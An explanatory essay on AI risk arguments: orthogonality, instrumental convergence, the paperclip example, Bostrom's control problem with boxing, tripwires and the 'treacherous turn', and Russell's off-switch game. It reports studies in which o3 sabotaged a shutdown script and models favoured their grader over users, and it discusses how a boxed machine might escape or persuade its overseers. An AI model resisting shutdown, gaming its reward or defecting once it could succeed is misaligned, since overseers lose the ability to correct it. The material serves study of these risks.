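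The story matters because more than one rule can fit the same training data. A network that has learned to recognise smiling faces might respond just as strongly to a microscopic drawing of one. A weak AI could get smiles only by helping people, so it would look well behaved while its designers tested it. A superintelligence with advanced manufacturing could get far more smiles by covering the galaxy with tiny drawings of them. Hibbard replied that the comparison does not hold for reinforcement learning (training by reward) in general, and that in his design people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness. That would help while people could still correct the machine, but Yudkowsky was worried about what would happen once they no longer could.

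In the same chapter, Yudkowsky summed up the new worry by writing that the AI "neither hates you, nor loves you", but that people consist of atoms it can use for something else. He also complained that the idea of Friendly AI was missing from AI research, "not just unpopular or unfunded", though he acknowledged that the standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, already mentioned the intelligence explosion. An archived article titled *Friendly artificial intelligence* quotes a later passage from the textbook that describes Yudkowsky's idea and cites the 2008 chapter.

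### The argument in three premises

By 2012 Yudkowsky's examples had grown into a general argument, which has three premises:

- **Orthogonality.** Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake.
- **Instrumental convergence.** Agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources.
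- **Difficulty of specification.** It is very hard to state a goal that stays safe when a highly capable system pursues it to the limit.

If all three claims are true, intelligence alone will not make a machine kind, most goals will give it reasons to take what people need, and its designers will struggle to find a goal that doesn't. Orthogonality alone does not imply that a superintelligence would be dangerous, since it also allows for one that only wants to serve people. Bostrom made that point in 2003, in the same paragraph as the first version of the paperclip example.

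### Orthogonality and Searle's objection

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated the orthogonality thesis using "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He allowed for exceptions, since a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a clever mind that urgently wished to be stupid might not stay clever for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it does not imply that designers could easily give a machine any goal they liked. Bostrom suspected that a goal such as calculating the digits of pi would be technically easier to build in than human values.

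One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is morally right and want to do it. Bostrom first answered with the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. But he did not rely on Hume, because even if moral beliefs can motivate, a stronger desire could override them, and a machine might be superb at planning while lacking whatever ability people use to grasp moral truths. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, points out that this defence relies on the possibility of final goals that are stable and overwhelming. That possibility is enough for a thesis about what minds could exist, but predicting what a real machine will do also requires showing that its goals would be like that, and the thesis gives no reason to think so.

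Some sceptics accept that AIs are not "automatically nice". The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) agreed with this when Yudkowsky asked which premise he denied, but he found the rest of the wording too full of jargon to judge.

The philosopher John Searle argued against the idea that a machine could have goals. His "Chinese room" thought experiment of 1980 imagines a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that a computer, which also just follows rules, understands nothing. He applied this argument to superintelligence in a 2014 review of Bostrom's book, writing that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" and are therefore no danger "all by themselves" (quoted in Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, 2014).

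A post on Oxford University Press's blog argues that this conclusion fails even if the Chinese room argument succeeds. Searle had accepted that only behaviour matters when a computer flies a plane or wins at chess, but held that people need fear a "malicious motivation" only if it is real, and therefore conscious. The weakness in this argument is that a machine can do harm without malice. A chess program beats its opponents without wanting to win in Searle's sense, and the traffic controller in Yudkowsky's footnote would kill pedestrians without wishing them harm.

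Yudkowsky's 2006 draft of his chapter offers a way to state the worry without referring to a machine's mind. He called a system an "optimization process" if it steers the future towards a small set of outcomes. A passenger who doesn't know the city can't predict which turns a friend will take to the airport, but can predict that they will get there. Similarly, an observer could predict where a machine's actions will lead without deciding whether it has real desires. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) concluded that Searle had hardly engaged with Bostrom's ideas. That seems right on the question of danger, though Searle's argument still matters to whether such a machine could suffer or deserve blame.

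### Instrumental convergence

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro described convergence before Bostrom named it. In a ten-minute conference talk in March 2008, later published as a transcript (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), he tried to show that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. He assumed only that the robot chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal.

Such a robot has a reason to improve its own software, because any improvement helps it in every later game. It has a reason to keep its present goal, because a future version with a different goal would play less chess. It also has a reason to prevent being switched off, because it would then play no chess. More computers and energy would help it play better, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting people to get them. Omohundro concluded that without careful design, it would act like "a human sociopath obsessed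 with playing chess".

He also expected advanced systems to make themselves more rational, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up better off. He doubted that designers could prevent self-improvement by forbidding it, since a clever system would try to get around the ban and might build a second system to do the forbidden work.

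Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, called these tendencies "drives". Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, wrote that the argument about being switched off was simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends, yet some audience members had stood up red-faced and screamed at him.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He observed that people have good reason to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. His list has five items: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He qualified each one in ways that popular accounts tend to omit. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve a particular copy. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. One with reliable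 advisers may have little use for more intelligence, and one that faces equally powerful rivals may lose more than it gains by grabbing resources.

Bostrom's argument is strongest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Such a machine could build self-copying spacecraft once and then collect resources across much of the universe with little further effort. A fast intelligence explosion could produce a machine like this. If progress were slower and many systems developed side by side, the qualifications Bostrom attached to his argument would apply to more of them.

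The argument that a machine would seek resources needs a further step to show that it would harm people. Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) adds a third thesis that Bostrom had left implicit in his argument, and explains that the danger comes from "good tricks" of means-end reasoning that are not benign. A machine that earned its resources by selling useful services would also fit the convergence thesis. Bostrom agreed that cooperation could be a machine's best plan for a time, but he feared that its behaviour would change as soon as it expected to do better without people.

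Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) objects that an algorithm's goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers defined. A chess program searches through moves on a board, and stopping an engineer from pulling the plug is not one of them, so extra computing power will never lead the program to it. The objection is correct about chess programs and is a good reason not to take Omohundro's robot literally. It applies much less to the AI agents of 2026, which write and run code on real computers. Their possible actions include copying files, sending messages and changing the software that monitors them.

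The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepted that a machine might act in the open world but doubted that its goals would push it so uniformly. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he used decision theory to work out what a perfectly rational agent would tend to do if its final desires were chosen at random. He found that it would lean towards keeping its desires, and towards choices that leave less to luck or give it more options later. He found no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the results support Bostrom's forecast of catastrophe weakly at best.

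An agent with random preferences tends to choose actions that keep more options open. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice between two. The agent's favourite of the three outcomes will be behind the second door two times out of three. If the second door leads to a choice between nine outcomes, the favourite will be there nine times out of ten.

A defender of Bostrom can answer that resources are a very general way to keep options open, and that companies will not pick goals at random. They want machines that finish large jobs, and resources help with almost any large job. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the thesis into a claim about which goals companies are likely to train into their systems. That claim depends on facts about training that neither Omohundro nor Bostrom had.

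### The paperclip example

Bostrom's 2003 paper mentions a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. He chose paperclips because they are trivial. The example illustrates all three premises. The machine is brilliant but has a silly goal, which illustrates orthogonality. It acquires factories, energy and computers and stops people from interfering, because this leads to more paperclips. Its designers wanted only a useful number of paperclips, but failed to specify that. Burden et al. use Bostrom's term "perverse instantiation" for cases like this, in which a machine does what its instructions specify in a way that nobody wanted.

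Burden et al. explain why asking for exactly one million paperclips may not solve the problem. After making and counting them, the machine can never be completely certain of the total, because it may have miscounted or one of its memory chips may be faulty. Counting again always makes success slightly more likely, so a machine with no other goal should keep counting, and eventually turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips. Bostrom's 2012 paper has a version with 32 paperclips, and *Superintelligence 12*, a later part of the reading-group guide to his book, has one with ten.

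Suppose the machine has a 1% chance of being wrong after its first count, and each recount lets it correct nine-tenths of the remaining errors. The first recount raises its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so the machine never has a reason to stop. If each recount also carried a penalty equal to losing 0.01 percentage points, the machine would stop after the second recount, as a sensible factory would.

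According to Bostrom's footnote, the machine seeks unlimited resources only if doing so has no relevant downside for it. The million-paperclip machine is therefore dangerous because its designers left out such a downside, and a low fixed target did not make up for that. Adding one is harder than it sounds. A charge for electricity would not restrain a machine that could build its own power stations, and a penalty for damage would require a list of everything people do not want damaged.

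The example also assumes that the machine maximises something. Burden et al. question this, because humans are generally intelligent and do not seem to maximise anything consistently. A system that accepted "probably about a million" might stop there, but it might not, because a plan that uses far too many resources still meets the target, and a system that accepts any adequate plan would not favour the modest one.

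In 2008, Yudkowsky answered the common objection that a superintelligence would know what its designers meant. Programmers joke about an instruction called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", which would make a computer ignore their mistakes. No computer does this automatically, and he thought writing code that did was a major technical problem. A wrong definition could also be disastrous. If the code defined "what I mean" as "whatever satisfies the programmer", a superintelligence might alter the programmer's brain to make the programmer feel satisfied.

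Language models have weakened part of this argument because they usually interpret ordinary requests sensibly. Any leading model asked for paperclips will assume that the user doesn't want people killed to make them. Understanding what people mean has turned out to be easier than the paperclip example suggests. The argument now concerns whether training also makes a system act on that understanding in every situation. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) still lists among its key points that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and it predicts human extinction if anyone builds one with anything like current methods.

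### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a way to avoid the problem of giving a machine safe goals. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), he advised donors against funding the institute and criticised its central argument. He distinguished an agent, which acts, from a tool, which shows its answer to a person. Google Maps, for example, finds the best route but does not drive the car. If an advanced AI were a tool, people could read its plan for making paperclips, see that it involved dismantling the Earth, and decline to carry it out. Karnofsky thought that software developers would naturally build tools and that the institute had neglected them. In Bostrom's terms, this proposal is closer to capability control (limiting what a system can do) than to motivation selection (shaping what it aims at).

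The institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, accepted several of Karnofsky's complaints about how it was run. Yudkowsky answered the technical point in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that Google Maps is safe because people understand exactly what makes one route better than another and can easily check the result, whereas a plan to reorganise an economy might have millions of steps and effects that no reader could foresee. A system that produced such plans would also have to choose which ones to present and how to explain them. If it chose whatever explanation worked best on its readers, it would already be influencing the world through them.

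This reply shows that a tool could be dangerous, but not that it would be as dangerous as an agent. A person who has to approve each step can at least refuse. Customer demand turned out to be a larger problem for Karnofsky. Bostrom had predicted in 2003 that a general superintelligence would be capable of acting on its own initiative, and by 2026 companies were selling AI agents because customers did not want to carry out every step themselves.

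Karnofsky later changed his mind about the importance of the subject, as he described in a 2016 document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. That year Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he led, made risks from advanced AI a major priority and gave $500,000 to MIRI, as the institute was now called. Open Philanthropy still had strong reservations about MIRI's research. Karnofsky now agreed that the problem deserved serious money, but this did not require him to accept the institute's account of how a catastrophe would happen.

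### Experiments on trained models

Omohundro and Bostrom reasoned about hypothetical machines, but in 2025 and 2026 several researchers tested whether real ones acquire goals that their developers did not intend.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o model extra training on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to selected unrelated questions about a fifth of the time, and some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class, the effect disappeared. The code was the same in both cases, so the model had apparently learned something about bad intentions as well as about code. As in the tank story, the training data fitted more than one lesson.

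In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish tested something close to Omohundro's chess robot. They gave OpenAI's o3 model simple mathematics problems and warned it partway through that the computer was about to shut down. o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when told to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that the behaviour disappeared if the instructions clearly stated that shutdown took priority over the problems. This suggests that o3 was mostly confused about which instruction to follow, though such confusion could still make a system hard to switch off.

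*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) provides the most direct evidence on unintended aims. During reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's work. Developers hope the model will learn to do what its users want, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. These two aims usually produce the same behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, took versions of o3 from successive stages of a single training run and taught each one that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions chose what the grader rewarded more often than earlier ones did.

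Omohundro had described a similar failure in 2008. He warned that if a chess robot's goal is to raise its internal count of games won, it can change the count without playing chess. He thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the outcomes they wanted in the world. Developers of today's models cannot write in a goal directly and can only reward behaviour, and the o3 result suggests that the reward can become part of what a model aims at.

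All of this supports the premise that safe goals are hard to specify, including for systems that people use. It gives much weaker support to the rest of the argument. The run that Højmark and colleagues studied included no safety training, so it does not show how strongly a finished product would favour its grader. Favouring the grader in a test is also very different from having a stable final goal and pursuing it for years against human opposition, and none of these models was a superintelligence with the power to act on such a goal. If Bostrom is right that a machine with bad goals would cooperate for as long as cooperation served those goals, good behaviour from today's models would not disprove the argument either.

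## The control problem, and how it differs from alignment and loss of control

If a machine's goals may turn out to be harmful, the people who build it need a way to make it do what they intended, or at least to stop it. Bostrom called this the control problem. Other writers have since used the phrase more broadly, and terms such as "alignment", "human control" and "loss of control" overlap with it but mean different things.

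### The question before it had a name

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio talk in which Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He added that even then people should feel "greatly humbled" as a species. Good also raised the question of control in 1965, with his proviso that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it.

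To engineers, a control problem meant steering a physical system, such as a boiler or an aircraft, towards a chosen state. Early writers on AI risk used other names for what is now called the control problem, including Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI". *Superintelligence 13*, the part of the online reading guide that covers Bostrom's chapter on control, lists 2012 work by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on "leakproofing" the Singularity, and by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues on controlling an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. It is not clear who first used "control problem" for superintelligence, but Bostrom's 2014 book made the phrase common.

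### Two principal–agent problems

In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines the control problem as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do". His chapter on it starts with the principal–agent problem from economics, which arises when one person (the principal) hires another (the agent) whose interests differ and who knows things the principal doesn't. The philosopher John Danaher, in a summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives the example of someone who pays an agent to find them a house. The agent wants the fee, will never have to live in the house, and can lie about how many houses they looked at.

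Bostrom finds two principal-agent problems in any project to build a superintelligence. The first is between the sponsor, perhaps a government or a rich investor, and the developers it hires. Sponsors have dealt with this problem for centuries, using remedies such as audits or paying managers in company shares so that they gain when the owners do. The second is the control problem, which is new and arises between the developers and the machine. The usual remedies assume that the principal can roughly follow what the agent is doing and can punish or dismiss an agent who cheats. Both assumptions may fail for a machine far more capable than its makers.

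Developers have one advantage over employers because they design the agent. But Bostrom insists they must have their control method in place before the machine becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it might have a "decisive strategic advantage". AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines this as enough superiority for one agent to control most of the universe's resources alone.

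Bostrom's statement doesn't specify whose intentions the machine should serve. A developer who solved the control problem would have a machine that does what the developer wants, which is good for everyone else only if the developer means well. A political scientist who commented on *Superintelligence 13* complained that other readers kept writing "we". In practice, states, companies and even rival agencies within one government would build such machines with different aims and levels of care.

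### Why good behaviour in a weak machine proves little

Bostrom thought that developers could not rely on watching a machine's behavior to check on it, because the machine might cooperate only while it was unlikely to succeed by acting alone. Suppose that a machine values cooperating with people at 10, acting alone and succeeding at 1,000, and acting alone and failing at 0. If its chance of success is p, acting alone is worth 1,000p on average, so the machine does better to cooperate as long as p is below 1%.

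A weak machine of this kind always cooperates. At a 0.5% chance of success, acting alone is worth only 5, which is less than cooperating is worth. At 2% it is worth 20, and the machine turns against its makers although its goals have not changed. A machine that really wanted to help would have the same record of cooperation up to that point, so the developers cannot use the record to tell which of the two they have built. Bostrom called this sudden change in behaviour a "treacherous turn".

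The calculation assumes a machine that plans ahead and judges its own chances well, but a weak machine may be bad at both. If it put its chance of success at 5% when the true figure was close to zero, it would act too early and fail, which would warn its developers. Good behaviour is therefore some evidence of safety, especially if developers watch many systems of gradually increasing ability. This evidence is weakest for a system that can work out what its developers are looking for.

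### Capability control

Bostrom sorts the possible remedies into two classes. Capability control limits what the machine can do, and motivation selection shapes what it tries to do. In the calculation above, capability control would lower the machine's chance of success or make failure worse for the machine, while motivation selection would change the 10 and the 1,000.

The simplest kind of capability control is boxing, which cuts the machine off from the world. Physical boxing denies the machine robot arms and a network connection. It may also require a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, because the machine might use its own circuits as a transmitter. Informational boxing restricts what the machine can learn and say. In the extreme case, the machine could only answer typed questions with yes or no. Bostrom feared that any box would have leaks nobody had thought of,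 just as few people would have thought that the circuits could transmit radio waves. Someone also has to read the machine's answers, and a clever machine might talk that person into letting it out.

Developers could instead stunt the machine by giving it slow hardware, little memory or data from a single field. The limits would have to be tight enough that the machine couldn't overcome them, but not so tight that it became an ordinary program. Even if a superintelligence had seen only facts about peptide chemistry, it might infer a good deal more about the wider world than the developers intended.

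Tripwires shut the project down when they detect an attempt to escape, a sudden jump in ability or a suspicious change in how the machine represents its goals. Bostrom also worried about the developers, who may lose patience and disable the tripwires if their project keeps getting shut down.

Incentive methods give the machine a reason to cooperate. If the machine in the example lost 1,000 instead of nothing when an attempt to act alone failed, it would cooperate until its chance of success passed 50.5%. Bostrom's most detailed proposal instead changes what the machine could gain. The machine would want only certain secret numbers, or "reward tokens", which its makers would hand over at intervals and would destroy if it tried to seize them. The next token would give it 99% of all the value it could ever get, the one after that 99% of the remainder, and so on, so all the tokens after the next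 one would together be worth only 1%.

Bostrom supposes that the next token holds 99% of the total reward, and that the machine has less than a 1% risk of losing it by cooperating and at least a 2% risk by defecting. Defecting then reduces its expected reward by about 0.99% of the total. It could gain at most the 1% in later tokens, and it could expect to receive nearly all of that by cooperating.

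The scheme is clever, but it depends on the machine trusting the people who hold the tokens. If they might die, lose power or make a mistake, the machine has a reason to take precautions that could be dangerous. The makers would also have to judge whether the work they were rewarding was good for them. Danaher finds the category confusing because it seems to overlap with motivation selection. He is right, since the scheme works only on a machine that already wants tokens and nothing else.

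According to *Superintelligence 13*, boxing, stunting and tripwires seem mostly to delay the problem. Even if one team keeps its machine in a box, a less careful team may release another. Customer demand for AI agents has also worked against boxing, as it did against Karnofsky's proposal to build AI as a tool rather than an agent.

### Motivation selection

Motivation selection would avoid this trade-off if it worked, because a machine that wanted the right things would not have to be weak. Bostrom describes four methods:

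- In direct specification, programmers work out what people value and write it into the machine. Yudkowsky's traffic controller and the paperclip machine are examples of how this can fail.
- Domesticity gives the machine modest goals, such as answering questions while affecting everything else as little as possible.
- In indirect normativity, the makers specify a procedure by which the machine works out the right standard for itself. Coherent extrapolated volition is an example.
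- Augmentation starts with a mind that already has acceptable motives, such as a person's, and makes it more intelligent.

A comment under the guide argues that few control methods can fall outside Bostrom's two classes. An agent has a goal and a way of working out how to reach it, so changing its behavior means changing one or the other. The commenter then noticed a third option, changing the world so that different actions serve the same goal.

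The economist Robin Hanson argues that people trust their neighbours because laws and institutions keep the peace, and seldom because they have checked their neighbours' values. He thinks the same institutions might keep the peace among many AIs. This is a reasonable hope if AI develops gradually and no system gets far ahead of the rest, but institutions offer much less protection against a single machine that is far more capable than everyone else.

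### Davis's review and Bensinger's reply

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought Bostrom had made the problem look much harder than it was. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) called the opening chapters of Bostrom's book the best survey he had seen of the possible routes to superintelligence, but criticized most of the rest. Rob Bensinger replied in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* and called the review one of the more substantive critiques of the institute's core assumptions.

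Davis objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that could grow almost without limit. Bensinger answered that Bostrom had offered his equations "for illustration only", and that the argument could be made about programming ability instead.

Davis also denied that much more intelligence must bring much more power. He pointed out that an elephant has a far larger brain than a mouse but does not rule over mice. He accused Bostrom of imagining a superintelligence as virtually omnipotent, able to outsmart eight billion people who were united against it. Bensinger replied that Bostrom had claimed less than this, and that people have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being omnipotent. He thought animal brains were a poor guide because computers could differ from brains far more than brains differ from one another. Bostrom had estimated that a machine could run at least a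 million times faster than a human brain, which would let it do about 115 years of thinking in an hour.

Davis answered the point about speed by arguing that a slow machine can do anything a fast one can if its owner is willing to wait. Bensinger replied that saving time is exactly the ability that worried Bostrom. Bensinger's argument is stronger, because people who need a century to respond to what a machine does in an hour cannot defend themselves. But bottlenecks would still matter. Bensinger conceded in a footnote that if the next breakthrough required a huge particle accelerator, the machine might have to wait for one and would then be easier to monitor.

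Bostrom and Davis disagreed most about ethics. Bostrom had stressed that programmers would have to define moral terms in a programming language and ultimately in operations on a computer's memory. This sounded to Davis like the 1960s arguments that machines could never be intelligent because they only manipulate registers. He considered an ordinary understanding of human ethics "one of the easier problems facing AI". He argued that a dangerous machine would need that understanding anyway, because it couldn't manipulate people well without knowing what they find shocking.

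Davis proposed a simple rule for a superintelligence. Its makers would choose a group of admirable people, and the machine, after reading their biographies, would do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The people should be dead, so that the machine could not influence their opinions. Davis did not want the machine to search for a better morality than ours, since it might find one under which it should replace us. He wrote that he would feel safer with a superintelligence that followed the morality of 1700 than with one that made such a search.

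Bensinger answered that a person can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them, and that a machine could likewise understand human morality without adopting it. He added that if developers write Davis's rule into an early and simple AI, they have to define its terms themselves and may get them wrong. If they wait until the AI is clever enough to understand the rule, they need some other reason to trust it in the meantime. Progress in ethics is also harder to check than progress in computer vision, because people disagree about the right answers and a machine that gets them wrong may be just as powerful.

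Davis was right that machines would learn to understand ethics along with everything else, as language models have. Bensinger's worry about defining the terms looks weaker now, but his distinction between understanding morality and acting on it has held up better.

Davis also thought it would be easy to build an off switch that a robot could not block. The makers could put a device inside the robot, out of its reach, that cuts the power on receiving a signal or, for something "more dramatic", sets off a small grenade. Bensinger replied only that shutdown buttons would have to be combined with solutions to other problems, including "corrigibility", a machine's willingness to accept correction. Stronger objections are that the device would not stop a copy of the program on another computer, and that a machine that cannot block the signal may still persuade people not to send it.

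Davis was sceptical, but he accepted that general AI could be dangerous and did not object to rules that would halt research far short of human intelligence. He disliked Bostrom's assumption that superintelligence was coming whatever people did.

### Russell's restatement

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, traced the control problem to the way AI researchers define intelligence. He made the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019) and summarised it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Since the field began, researchers have mostly called a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective, and the machine works out how to achieve it. Russell calls this the "standard model".

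The standard model works well for chess, where the objective is complete, but not for tasks where a safe goal is hard to specify. Russell's example is the algorithms that select social media posts. Their objective is usually to get more clicks, and he argues that they learn to make users more predictable, which may have contributed to political extremism.

For Russell, the mistake was to take a definition that suits people and apply it to machines. People are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but machines should pursue ours. He proposed three principles:

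1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. It learns about them from human behaviour.

Russell's proposal changes Bostrom's picture of the principal and the agent. An employer has to pay and supervise an employee because the employee has interests of their own. Russell's machine has no such interests, but it doesn't know exactly what its principal wants. The proposal is a form of motivation selection in which nobody has to write down the final goal in advance.

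Researchers had mostly ignored uncertainty about objectives because it seemed to make no difference. A machine that was uncertain whether a patient would prefer a longer life or a more comfortable one could act on the average of the two. Russell explains that this is a mistake if the machine can still learn more about the patient's preferences, because it may do better to ask first.

### The off-switch example

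Omohundro's chess robot resisted being switched off because its goal was fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, studied a robot that is unsure of its goal. In their game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide. Only the person knows how good the plan would be for them.

Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

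- If it acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it lets the person decide, the person approves the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best to leave the off switch alone, even without built-in obedience, because the person presses it only when the action would have been a mistake by the robot's own standard. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) reports Russell's original version, in which an assistant named Rob must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking it without asking is worth 10 on average, while asking her first is worth 18.

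Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that if the person always chooses correctly, asking them is never worse than the robot's best alternative, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The person's choice has to depend on what is good for them. If the switch went off at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to leave it working.

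### How deference fades

The robot gains less from asking as it grows more certain. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −10, and only the robot's confidence changes.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking a person who never errs | Gain from asking | Human error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
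| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The last column matters because real people make mistakes. In this example, the robot should ask only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot. A robot that is 99% sure has a reason to bypass anyone who gives the wrong answer more than 1% of the time.

It can be desirable for a machine not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and no parent would want the toddler to be able to switch it off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell. When a person is not perfectly rational, a machine that works out what they really want can serve them better than one that follows their literal orders.

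Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a robot's incentive to defer to a person as σ²r − |μ|c when its beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The term r measures how strongly the person's approval depends on the action's real value, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty strengthens the incentive, but designers cannot simply maximize it, because the robot would then be too unsure to propose anything useful. This problem worsens as the number of actions the robot has to choose from grows.

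Neth gives two reasons why a robot might not defer. First, the proof assumes that the robot maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. A machine designed to take special care over worst cases might reasonably avoid information that could mislead it. Second, people give misleading answers because they lie, deceive themselves or speak unclearly. In Neth's version of the hotel example, the value to Alice lies between −10 and 90, so Rob is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. If Alice gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. The limit is so low because Alice would lose little from a bad booking but could lose a lot by missing a good one.

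Russell had hoped that designers would not have to write down the right objective. Neth concludes that they would instead have to give the machine the right initial beliefs about people, which is presumably just as hard. Two other papers study variants of the off-switch game. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that even when the person is perfectly rational, the robot may interfere with the switch if it has information that the person lacks.

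Yudkowsky and others at MIRI raised a further objection, the problem of "fully updated deference". *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains it with a story. Developers try to build Russell's machine but make a mistake, and it ends up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It doesn't know the colour, so it has something to learn from people. But it can resist being switched off, find out that they like red, and make red paperclips. A machine that could foresee this would have a reason to protect itself from the start.

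Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a version of this gap. In their game, the robot can learn about the objective only from the person's decision about the switch. If it could also learn about the objective in another way, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide.

Russell replied in the post that the paperclip machine could be certain of something so absurd only if its designers had given it initial beliefs that ruled out the truth. Otherwise, he argued, it would remain cautious and keep asking. He added that if its final view of human preferences were 0.1% wrong, people would still get at least 99.9% of the benefit. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning when it no longer expects useful evidence, which may be long before it is certain. He expected any learning rule people now know how to write to leave the machine far from human values at that point.

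Russell's design gives a machine a good reason to accept correction while it is still learning what people want. Once the machine is certain, it no longer has that reason, and people's safety depends on whether it learned correctly. Ignoring the off switch does no harm if the machine is right, but people need the switch most when the machine is certain and wrong.

The design also doesn't match how developers build the leading systems. According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a process that trains a model by rewarding its behaviour has no natural place for uncertainty about the objective. Russell replied that this is a problem only for deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and that future systems might combine deep learning with more programmable methods. The leading models of 2026 still depend on deep learning.

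### Control, alignment and loss of control

Russell uses "control" more broadly than Bostrom does. The philosopher Vincent Müller separated the two uses in his 2020 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. In the narrow sense, for which he cites Bostrom, the control problem is how people can remain in control of an AI system once it is superintelligent. In the wide sense, for which he cites Russell, it is how to make sure an AI system turns out well by human standards. Müller notes that some people call this "value alignment".

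A system can be controlled without being aligned, as a hostile superintelligence in a perfect box would be. It can also be aligned without being controlled, if it is benevolent but nobody can switch it off. Bostrom's chapter covers both ways of getting a machine to do what its makers intend, and alignment is roughly the aim of motivation selection. In the 2026 revision of *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, Müller gives only the narrow sense. He adds that the debate is now mostly about aligning a system's values at the design stage, because a superintelligence already in use would be so difficult to control.

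The word "alignment" probably comes from Russell too. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, traces it to the phrase "the value alignment problem" in an essay he wrote in November 2014. Bensinger picked it up from there, and Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015. Paul Christiano, a researcher, renamed his blog from AI Control to AI Alignment sometime between 2016 and 2018. In another LessWrong thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, one contributor recalls that Russell suggested the word to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly as a name for the field. Another found that earlier papers had sometimes described AI as aligned with human values, but only as one wording among many. Much of this history rests on memory, but the accounts agree in crediting Russell with the term.

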